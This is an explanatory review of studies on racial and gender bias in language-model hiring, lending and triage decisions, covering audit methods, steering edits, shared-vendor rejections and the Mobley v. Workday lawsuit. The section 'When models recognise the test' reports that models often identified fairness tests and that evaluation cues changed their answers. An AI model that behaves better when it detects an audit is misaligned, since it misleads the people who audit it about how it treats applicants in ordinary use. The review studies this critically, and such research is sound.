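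With real activations the match is only approximate, because names also change numbers that don't lie along u. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender. They first tried removing the race and gender directions entirely, but this damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Moving activations to the midpoint keeps them closer to their usual values. These are the results with Meta's details, along with the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

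| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Advanced before | Advanced after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 | +0.6 | 40% | 33% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.3 | −0.2 | 54% | 67% | −3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | −3.8 | −0.5 | 83% | 87% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | −2.1 | +0.5 | 80% | 79% | −0.5 points |

The edit worked much better than the instructions, and it also reduced bias from a cue that was not used to build it. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The edit mostly eliminated this gap too, which deleting names from resumes would not have done.

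Equal treatment did not always bring the two groups to a rate between their old ones. Mistral's rate for Black names fell from 46 to 33 percent, while its rate for White names barely moved. Gemma 3 12B advanced more candidates from both groups than before, so an employer who welcomed the equal rates might still object to the extra interviews.

The method also requires access to the model's activations, which employers who use a closed model such as Claude or GPT do not have. Developers could instead address the problem in post-training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes giving a model equal average rewards on pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic details, but only when those details should not affect the answer. The right answer to a medical question, for example, can depend on sex.

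### Equal decisions with unequal internals

A model can also give two groups equal results while representing them differently internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. The average difference between its activations for the two groups grew steadily from layer to layer, then almost disappeared in the last one.

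To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations. Pushing approved White-named applications towards the Black average at certain middle layers turned almost all of them into denials, but pushing denied Black-named applications towards the White average changed few decisions. In another model, Qwen 2.5, approvals for Black names were easier to overturn.

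These experiments show that the model could use the information, but they exaggerate the effect of a name by multiplying the original difference by 40, which produces a larger difference than any real name would. The original difference was about 1 percent of the size of a typical activation both in the middle of the model and near the end, so it grew between those points mainly because all activations grew. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which suggests that race matters, but those differences were also originally smaller.

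In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for an internal representation closer to a judgment about candidates. They computed an "expertise" direction by subtracting a model's average activation for novices' statements from its average for experts' statements, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." Pushing activations along this direction changed how many candidates three small models would hire. On resumes like those Karvonen and Marks used, candidates' positions along the direction varied with race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

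A model can represent two names differently without being biased, because it must distinguish Emily from Lakisha to address a letter correctly. A lower estimate of Lakisha's competence would more plausibly count as bias. Fuentes and Mueller count it as bias whenever an irrelevant characteristic affects a model's internal estimate of someone's abilities, even if the output stays the same. This is reasonable if their expertise score really is such an estimate. That is doubtful for one of their models, Llama 3 8B, because the candidates it rejected often had higher scores than those it accepted.

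A difference inside a model does an applicant no harm if it doesn't affect the model's decisions, but another prompt could make the model use it. This is a realistic worry, because Gemma 3 12B treated names equally in the mortgage test and the plain hiring test, but favoured Black names by 10 points once the prompt described Meta. The internal experiment, however, suggested that the model might turn against Black applicants. Tests of a model's internals can show that equal results may not hold under another prompt, but they don't yet predict which group will be disadvantaged.

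### Overcorrection or a response to stated identity

The usual explanation for the reversal, which Gao and colleagues also give, is that post-training meant to counter human prejudice overcorrected. The gaps are consistent in direction and grew after post-training, which supports this explanation. But the pretrained models studied by Wang and colleagues already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, so post-training strengthened a preference instead of reversing one. Those models chose almost at random, so their choices are weak evidence of what they had learned in pretraining. The evidence that post-training went too far is therefore stronger than the evidence that there was a prejudice against Black candidates to correct. The term "overcorrection" also implies that favouring a disadvantaged group is a mistake, which is a separate moral question.

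Overcorrection doesn't apply to every judgment, either. Keita and colleagues tested five models, most of them older, and found that they estimated higher salaries for men. In a smaller test that changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter gave the man a higher estimate, but only one of four told to act as a senior expert did. Post-training may have taught models to be more careful about hiring decisions than about pay.

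Another possibility is that models respond mainly to stated identity. A line that gives an applicant's race resembles the examples about discrimination in safety training, while a name may have little effect. This would explain why the 14-model name audit found mostly small gaps. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) offers some support, finding that most models showed less bias in moral dilemmas when names replaced explicit labels. But in the pain cases of Young and Matthews, neither stated race nor names made a significant difference.

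The hiring evidence counts against the idea that names hardly matter. Karvonen and Marks never stated anyone's race, yet when the prompt included details about Meta, five of their seven models had larger gaps than the average Wang and colleagues found, which was equivalent to about 4 points in an equal contest. The name was also the main source of women's advantage in the Japanese test. Gemini 2.5 Flash provides the most useful comparison. Its gap was about half a point in both the name audit and Karvonen and Marks's plain test, but more than 8 points with the details about Meta. Since the cue was a name in all three tests, the rest of the prompt must have made the difference.

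Both explanations could be true, since post-training could create the preference while the cue and the prompt determine how strongly it shows. To separate them, researchers could give pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models identical resumes, once with names and once with race stated, using equally selective prompts in both cases.

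## Why audits of the same kind disagree

Some audits have found that chat models favour White or male applicants, others that they favour Black or female applicants, and others that they treat everyone alike, even though the audits used nearly the same method. The age of the model explains part of the disagreement, since the one 2023 model in the 14-model name audit favoured White names and the later ones did not. But audits of GPT-3.5 alone also disagree, so the way researchers ask the question must matter too.

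*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues that found opposite gender biases in the same two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The models preferred women's names when choosing from a set of candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when given one candidate at a time. The tasks differed in both the output and the number of candidates shown, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

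### Rating, ranking and dividing money

To separate such causes, Lukk gave 14 models the same 600 invented appeals in several formats. The appeals asked for help with medical bills, rent or education and were signed with White, Black, Hispanic or Asian names. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had a small advantage. When the models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below White ones, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings, while Black claimants had no clear advantage or disadvantage.

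Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, most models gave everyone the same amount almost every time. When each claimant told a different story, which made the racial comparison less obvious, the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of this increase may be noise. Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences raise the average, and there are almost none when a model splits the money equally.

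Side-by-side comparison doesn't always hurt the disadvantaged group. Rozado (2026) reports that models comparing a man's resume with a woman's chose the woman more often, but treated men and women almost equally when they assessed resumes one at a time.

### Five models in three domains

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care first). They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 12 profiles per domain and gave each one 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. Some rankings contained the same application under four names. Others mixed stronger and weaker applications, with each race appearing equally often at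 every quality level and list position.

Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men. They made these four comparisons in every combination of three domains and three formats, for a total of 36. Chance alone would make about two of the 36 look significant at the usual one-in-twenty level, so they required stronger evidence for each. None met the stricter standard, and the reversal did not appear. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants, and the rates for Black and White applicants differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

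A study can also find nothing because it is too imprecise. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Measured disparity | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The study clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The effects Lukk reported are of the smaller kind.

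The stronger check is an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, and concludes that a gap is smaller than the margin only if the data rule out anything larger. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The largest gap still compatible with the data is roughly

bound = size of the estimated gap + 1.645 × standard error

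where the standard error measures the uncertainty of the estimate. The first 150 hiring rankings per model gave a bound of 0.174 places, far too large. After seeing this, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 more per model, and the combined data gave 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 places, which is inside the margin. They did not extend the lending and triage rankings, where the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places. A penalty of the size Lukk reported could exist there without showing up.

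The hiring test's bound of 0.052 comes from comparing Black applicants with White ones, but Lukk's penalty of 0.067 was for Asian claimants. The test therefore doesn't rule out a penalty of that size for Asian applicants.

The ratings are also consistent with a small bias in favour of Black applicants, who scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending. Both differences would have been statistically significant without the correction for 36 comparisons. The hiring figure amounts to one extra point for about one Black applicant in 20. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that readers could take this as a small, consistent advantage, an interpretation that seems at least as plausible as no effect. But the advantage may depend on how the model answers, since in hiring it shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009 when they reran two of the models with reasoning switched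 on.

They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The results pointed in the same directions as Lukk's, but the margins of error were too wide to confirm either effect. The reversal may depend on something about charity appeals, or on the requirement that Lukk's models rank claimants in a strict order.

### List order and forced choices

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first application listed gained an average of 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that being listed first mattered about as much as any demographic cue. If an audit always listed the White candidate first, this advantage would look like racial bias.

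The favoured position in the resume order varies. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on resumes for Indian jobs and found that candidates presented later had the advantage. With two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a weaker resume usually beat a stronger one when the weaker one came second.

Order has more influence when the model must choose between equally good options. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had small, older models choose which of two given names best fitted a sentence about an activity such as filling out taxes. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the name listed first were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the other. This effect was larger than the effects of gender, age and race. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that all five models leaned towards White-associated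 names, but in their own estimates two leaned very slightly the other way.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that a disparity between groups depended on whether models had to choose a winner. The study used resumes for professional jobs in Sydney, with details such as community work that suggested an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background. When nine open models had to pick one resume, one group's selection rate was 0.39 times the Anglo rate, which in direct contests would mean about 28 wins against 72. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94 percent of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Scores out of 100 for minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points on average.

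Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. This is a little too strong, because an employer with one interview slot left has to choose even between identical applicants. But few real applicants are identical, and a model forced to choose between two who are often picks the one listed first. That choice reveals little about how the model would treat people with different qualifications.

### When models recognise the test

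Vohra and Ravikiran later showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained the same application under four names associated with different races, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time when answering in their own words and every time when choosing from a list of purposes. For the disguised rankings, the figures were 2 and 70 percent. Seeing "fairness test" on the list seems to have led the models to choose it, because they also chose it for 74 percent of disguised rankings in which all the names came from the same group.

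The models tied all four candidates in every obvious racial test. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they labelled 89 percent of those sets as fairness tests too. The ties therefore don't establish that the models recognised a test and hid a preference. The models may have tied candidates because they recognised a test, or simply because the candidates were equally good and the instructions allowed ties. Either way, the ties don't show how the models would rank unequal candidates, so all the useful ranking evidence in this study comes from the disguised sets.

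Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in an experiment on donation bets, which did not involve race. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) examined gender bias under more and less obvious tests. According to Lukk's summary, prompts that looked like evaluations drew more socially desirable answers. A result of "no bias" from an obvious test is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use.

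This objection applies less to audits that show the model one applicant at a time, as the 14-model audit did. When asked an open-ended question, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested never described a single application as a fairness test. When choosing from a list, they picked that answer in anywhere from 10 percent of cases (Claude Sonnet 5) to 96 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), though the list probably inflates these numbers.

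### Names and gendered wording

Changing more than the name can make a gap look larger. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 resumes, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. But one version might belong to "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and another to "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

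The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, mostly older systems. Each was tested as both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

To find out how much of this came from the wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the resumes and also paired male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording. They left out GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had retired. For the ordinary recruiter, the gap in favour of men divides as follows:

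| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Gendered wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For the senior expert, the name, title and pronouns clearly affected estimates only in Llama, raising them by 1.99 percent for men. The wording again raised estimates in all four models, by 1.49 to 2.85 percent.

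The wording effect could hurt women if they describe themselves as people managers more often than men do. It is not straightforward gender bias, though, because a man who describes himself that way loses money too, and technical leads may really earn more. An audit that changes only names would not detect the effect.

Separating the two effects also helps explain why GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men in the name audit by Gao and colleagues, but gave the male versions higher estimates in the main salary test. The table suggests that the wording caused the male advantage, because the name, title and pronouns alone did not favour men. In DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, however, these cues did raise men's estimates, so salary estimates can still show a bias that an interview decision does not.

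A cue also has to be strong enough for the model to detect. In Chen and Xiao's study, models identified every applicant's background when the cues were explicit. With faint cues, the success rate fell to between 9 and 69 percent, depending on the model. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models identified the intended group in at least 98.5 percent of Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but in only 8 percent of White ones, mostly because they classified the group as unclear. The study's comparisons with White applicants are therefore hard to interpret. Those comparisons also varied much more from model to model than the gender gap did.

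### Context and the quality of candidates

An audit can miss a bias if its candidates are too well qualified. Chen and Xiao's invented applicants met every essential requirement, and most of the models shortlisted all of them, so no group could have an advantage in those models' results. Yes-or-no answers can also hide differences. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's resume, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still recommended the applicant every time. A yes-or-no answer that stays the same after the loss of three required qualifications is unlikely to reveal a small effect of a name.

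*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a July audit of three models, tried to bring out bias by using weaker candidates, more casual prompts, and language about "culture fit" like that in real hiring. It confirmed that the models could distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Bias by race and gender remained very small, although the one open model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the resumes were constructed.

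This is better evidence than a null result from a single easy test, but it does not rule out larger gaps elsewhere. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with a plain prompt, then much larger gaps once they added realistic company details. The two audits used different models and kinds of context, so one model's fairness under pressure is weak evidence of another's.

A false gap can also appear if the groups don't get equally good resumes. In a side test by Vohra and Ravikiran, the Black names ended up on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 points under the original prompt, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. Under a reworded prompt, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43, which could look like a penalty produced by the new wording. The effect vanished when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

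### Averages and individual applicants

All these comparisons are between group averages, which can be equal even if the name decides who gets an interview. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and a model scores four resumes under two names:

| Resume | Score as Greg | Score as Jamal | Who gets the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 66 | Greg |
| B | 66 | 76 | Jamal |
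| C | 71 | 68 | Greg |
| D | 68 | 71 | Jamal |

Both names average 70.25 and get two interviews each, so the callback gap is zero, even though changing the name changes the result for every resume. GPT-5.4-mini's results in the 14-model audit were a milder case, with 871 split decisions favouring the White-named applicant and 904 favouring the Black-named one.

Roy and colleagues tested whether resume scores were affected by Indian surnames linked to Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection against discrimination. They found no significant difference on average, but some individual scores varied greatly. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same resume 85 points under both "Pooja Nadar", with a protected-group surname, and "Pooja Duraisamy", with a comparison surname. After the researchers removed two qualifications, Nadar scored 55 and Duraisamy 78. For another job,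 Nemotron gave "Sneha Yadav", whose surname they linked to a protected group, 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55. Roy and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an applicant's name changes a resume summary, which a recruiter might read in place of the resume. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented resumes, with eight names for each resume. In each summary, three sentences described the applicant's experience and a fourth assessed how well it fitted the job. The factual sentences barely changed with the name. The assessment usually changed little too, but in rare cases it changed a lot. For one chief executive job, Llama wrote that the applicant had "the ability to direct staff" when the resume had an Asian woman's name, but listed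 "staff management" as experience when the same resume had a Black man's name.

Nghiem and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini score the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. When it read only the assessments, which a Gemma model had written, the scores for the eight names differed by at least two points for 14.0 percent of resumes. The figure was 5.4 percent when it read the full resumes and 5.9 percent when it read complete summaries. The assessments alone did not consistently help or hurt any group, so an audit of group averages would have passed the version in which names changed individual scores the most.

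Much of this instability has little to do with race or gender. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the assessment, the tone also changed greatly when the model summarised the same resume again under the same name. But large changes were more common between names of different races than between names of the same race, so race probably plays some part. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers have the model summarise each resume twice under the same name and send applicants whose assessments change sharply to a human reviewer. This precaution takes little effort and requires no information about anyone's race.

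## From a model's score to a rejected applicant: human reviewers, employers and the law

Sending a doubtful case to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer can still change the result. With thousands of applications per job, recruiters may never open the rejected ones. Whether a model's bias affects an applicant therefore depends on how the employer and its recruiters use the score.

### From the vendor to the recruiter

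Most employers buy screening software from a vendor. The most detailed public records of how such software works in practice come from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on short online games rather than resumes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. An application went through these steps:

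1. The employer picked at least 50 current employees in the role, and pymetrics trained a model to tell their game results from those of random people in its database.
2. The applicant played 12 or 16 games, which measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks.
3. The model gave the applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. Some employers preferred three colours or five tiers.
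4. The employer chose whom to interview, usually from the recommended applicants.

The software did not recommend about 42 percent of applications. Recruiters probably read few of these, because the average position drew 2,404 applications.

The employer's settings can change the effect of a biased score a great deal. Suppose a model scores Black applicants a tenth of a standard deviation lower than equally good White ones, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve:

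| Threshold lets through | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Callback gap | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of White applicants | 50% | 46% | 4.0 points | 0.92 |
| One in 20 | 5% | 4.05% | 0.95 points | 0.81 |
| One in 100 | 1% | 0.76% | 0.24 points | 0.76 |

A stricter threshold makes the gap smaller in percentage points but larger in relative terms. The vendor's model is the same in all three rows, so an employer could not determine from an audit of the model alone which row describes its own hiring.

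Recruiters can then widen or narrow the gap. If Black applicants pass the score threshold at 0.92 times the rate of White applicants, and recruiters also pick Black candidates from the shortlist at 0.92 times the rate of White ones, the overall ratio is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Recruiters with an equally strong preference for Black candidates would cancel out the model's bias. An employer could also remove that bias by switching the scores off, or by having someone read every application without seeing its score.

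Recruiters sometimes shortlist applicants despite low scores. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools, in which people ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18 to 31 percent of the time.

### Recruiters who follow biased advice

Even a recruiter who reads every resume may not correct the model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 high- and low-status jobs with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled how biased the advice was. The candidates had comparable resumes, with names and affinity-group memberships that suggested they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

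Participants chose the groups at about equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. Some participants followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant.

Reviewers who took an Implicit Association Test, a timed word-sorting task, before screening the resumes were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes about race and status. This improvement is modest and might not last through a recruiter's working week.

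The 90 percent figure is a maximum, not the usual rate. The candidates were also equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI's advice. People might resist more if the AI preferred an obviously weaker candidate. But a name is most likely to change a model's answer when candidates are close, so the experiment covers the cases that matter most. If a newer model favours Black applicants, recruiters will probably pass that preference on too. Since participants chose evenly when they had no advice, it seems worth having recruiters record their own choice before they see the model's.

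Studies of real employers have found mixed overall effects from algorithmic recommendations. One study, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, found that human judgments were more discriminatory with the recommendations than without them. Others found that following the recommendations led employers to better or less traditional candidates.

### One model at many employers

A popular model affects applicants at many employers at once, unlike a prejudiced recruiter, who affects one employer's applicants. This can matter even if the average amount of discrimination stays the same.

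Suppose ten Black applicants each apply to ten employers. If one employer rejects every Black applicant and the other nine are fair, each applicant loses one of their ten chances. Now suppose all ten employers use the same model, which wrongly rejects one of the ten applicants, perhaps because of an unusual name. That person loses all ten chances and the others lose none. Discrimination causes ten rejections in both cases, so an audit of average rejection rates would find no difference.

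If employers decide independently and each rejects a share r of applicants, then

chance of rejection by all k employers = r^k

If they all use one model with the same threshold and the same information, the chance stays at r however many applications someone sends. With r at 42 percent, the average for pymetrics, the figures are:

| Applications | Independent decisions | One shared model | Actual share rejected everywhere |
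|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 42% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 42% | 4% |

The last column comes from the pymetrics records. Its figures fall between those in the other two columns, probably because pymetrics used several hundred different models but based them on many of the same game results, which it kept for 330 days. The figure for four applications is based on more than 35,000 people, but the figure for ten is uncertain because only 522 people sent exactly that many, and 4 percent of them is about 21 people.

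The simple formula ignores differences between positions. Bommasani and colleagues accounted for them by using each position's own rejection rate, and still found many more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. They conclude that such correlated rejections appear to be distinctive to algorithmic hiring, because rejections in Kline and colleagues' field experiment closely matched the independent pattern.

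This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues used fictitious applicants designed to be about equally appealing, while the pymetrics records cover real people. Real applicants differ in ability, and many employers will reject a weak one even if every recruiter decides independently. The pymetrics records include no independent measure of ability, so although the rejections were certainly correlated, it is unclear how much of the correlation came from sharing a vendor. A fairer baseline would come from following real applicants through many employers that don't share a vendor.

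The rejected applicants could still have been recommended for other jobs. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful person was recommended by 52. But people apply to only a few of those jobs. In a simulation where they applied to a wider range of related jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

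*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises the good objection that sharing a model doesn't change how many applicants end up without a job. If 150 people apply for 100 jobs, 50 will miss out either way, though a shared ranking changes which 50. An applicant rejected by one employer may also be hired by another that uses the same ranking, because the top candidates can take only one job each and the other employers then move down the list. This argument fits a ranking better than a fixed threshold, since an employer that never looks below the threshold may not reach the people there. It also doesn't answer the worry about bias, because a shared model could leave the same people out every time, whereas separate recruiters would reject people for different weaknesses and out of different prejudices.

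### The legal tests

American law distinguishes two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, and proving it usually requires showing intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without a good enough business reason. These correspond roughly to direct and indirect discrimination.

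To screen for disparate impact, regulators use the four-fifths rule:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. For example, if an employer advances 600 of 1,000 White applicants (60 percent) and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45 percent), the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. The standard test statistic is 3.9, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the statistic would be 1.2, and chance could reasonably explain the difference.

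Passing or failing the four-fifths rule doesn't determine whether a practice is legal. If a practice fails, the employer can argue that it is job-related and necessary, and the applicants can reply that another method would serve the employer as well with less disparity. Rejecting someone because of race is illegal however small the average gap, so a practice can pass and still be illegal. The contact rates in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, for example, give a ratio of 0.92, which passes easily. The rule also protects White applicants. In one test by Karvonen and Marks, GPT-4o advanced White names half as often as Black ones, a ratio of 0.5, which would fail.

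The result can depend on whether the auditor pools different jobs. If 60 percent of White applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants advance for one job, and the rates are reversed for another, the pooled ratio is 1 when both jobs have the same number of applicants from each group. Pooling had a similar effect at pymetrics. Across all positions, its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, compared with 4 of 877 for White applicants. About 26 percent of applications from Black applicants went to those 82 positions. If those applications had succeeded at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 would have advanced.

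These failures occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and the games contained no names. They are good evidence that a vendor's pooled audit can hide large disparities at particular employers. They don't prove that the models undervalued Black applicants, because nobody measured how well the applicants would have done the jobs. Another limitation is that most applicants didn't report their race.

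### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of a vendor's responsibility is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another application was for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was already doing for that employer as a contractor.

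Mobley claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. His resume lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which could act as a proxy for race. He also alleges that personality tests on the platform screen out people with depression and anxiety.

Workday replied that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin partly disagreed. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had it do a traditional task of employers, rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and that it made no difference whether software or a person did this.

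Lin supported this with a hypothetical case in which employers use a hiring tool without knowing that the vendor built it to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a persuasive reason to cover vendors, though it helps most when a vendor meant to discriminate. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not adequately alleged that Workday intended any, but let his disparate impact claims proceed.

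The case then grew:

- **May 2025.** Lin let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group, called a collective. More than 15,000 have done so. In July she included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- **June 2026.** Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. As Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports, she also kept a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The claims for Black applicants, women and people over 40 remained.
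- **September 2026.** The plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their allegation that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this.
- **November 2026.** Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The hearing on both requests is on March 9, 2027.

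Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology looks only at job qualifications. The technology could still have a disparate impact, because a qualification can be a proxy for a protected trait. Workday makes a stronger case in its November filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. It argues that two companies built the three disputed features with different data, that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000 people. If so, Workday might be an employer's agent for one job and only a supplier for another, which would make a single nationwide case difficult.

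Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This argument is less convincing, because most applications fail at any employer. The relevant test is whether Black applicants failed more often, relative to similar White applicants, at employers that used the features than at those that did not.

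A long run of rejections is weak evidence for the same reason. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had the same 7.6% chance of an offer, about 40 of every 100,000 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers through bad luck alone. The real number would be much higher, because some applicants are weaker than others. A rejection within an hour, in the middle of the night, is better evidence that software made the decision, but the software could have applied a simple rule, such as requiring a licence.

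These are allegations and arguments, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. No public audit seems to show how it treats Black applicants. The complaint alleges that Workday's tools incorporate "pymetrics", but results from the pymetrics games are not evidence about the resume features now in dispute.

### Enforcement and hiring-specific rules

Private lawsuits like Mobley's matter more now because the federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate impact law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had backed Mobley in court. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give disparate impact cases low priority. That September, the Associated Press reported that the commission had told its staff in an internal memo to close complaints based only on disparate impact.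 The order did not repeal the law, so applicants can still sue, and employers remain liable for tools they buy. But an applicant usually cannot see the scores or other people's results, which a federal investigator could demand.

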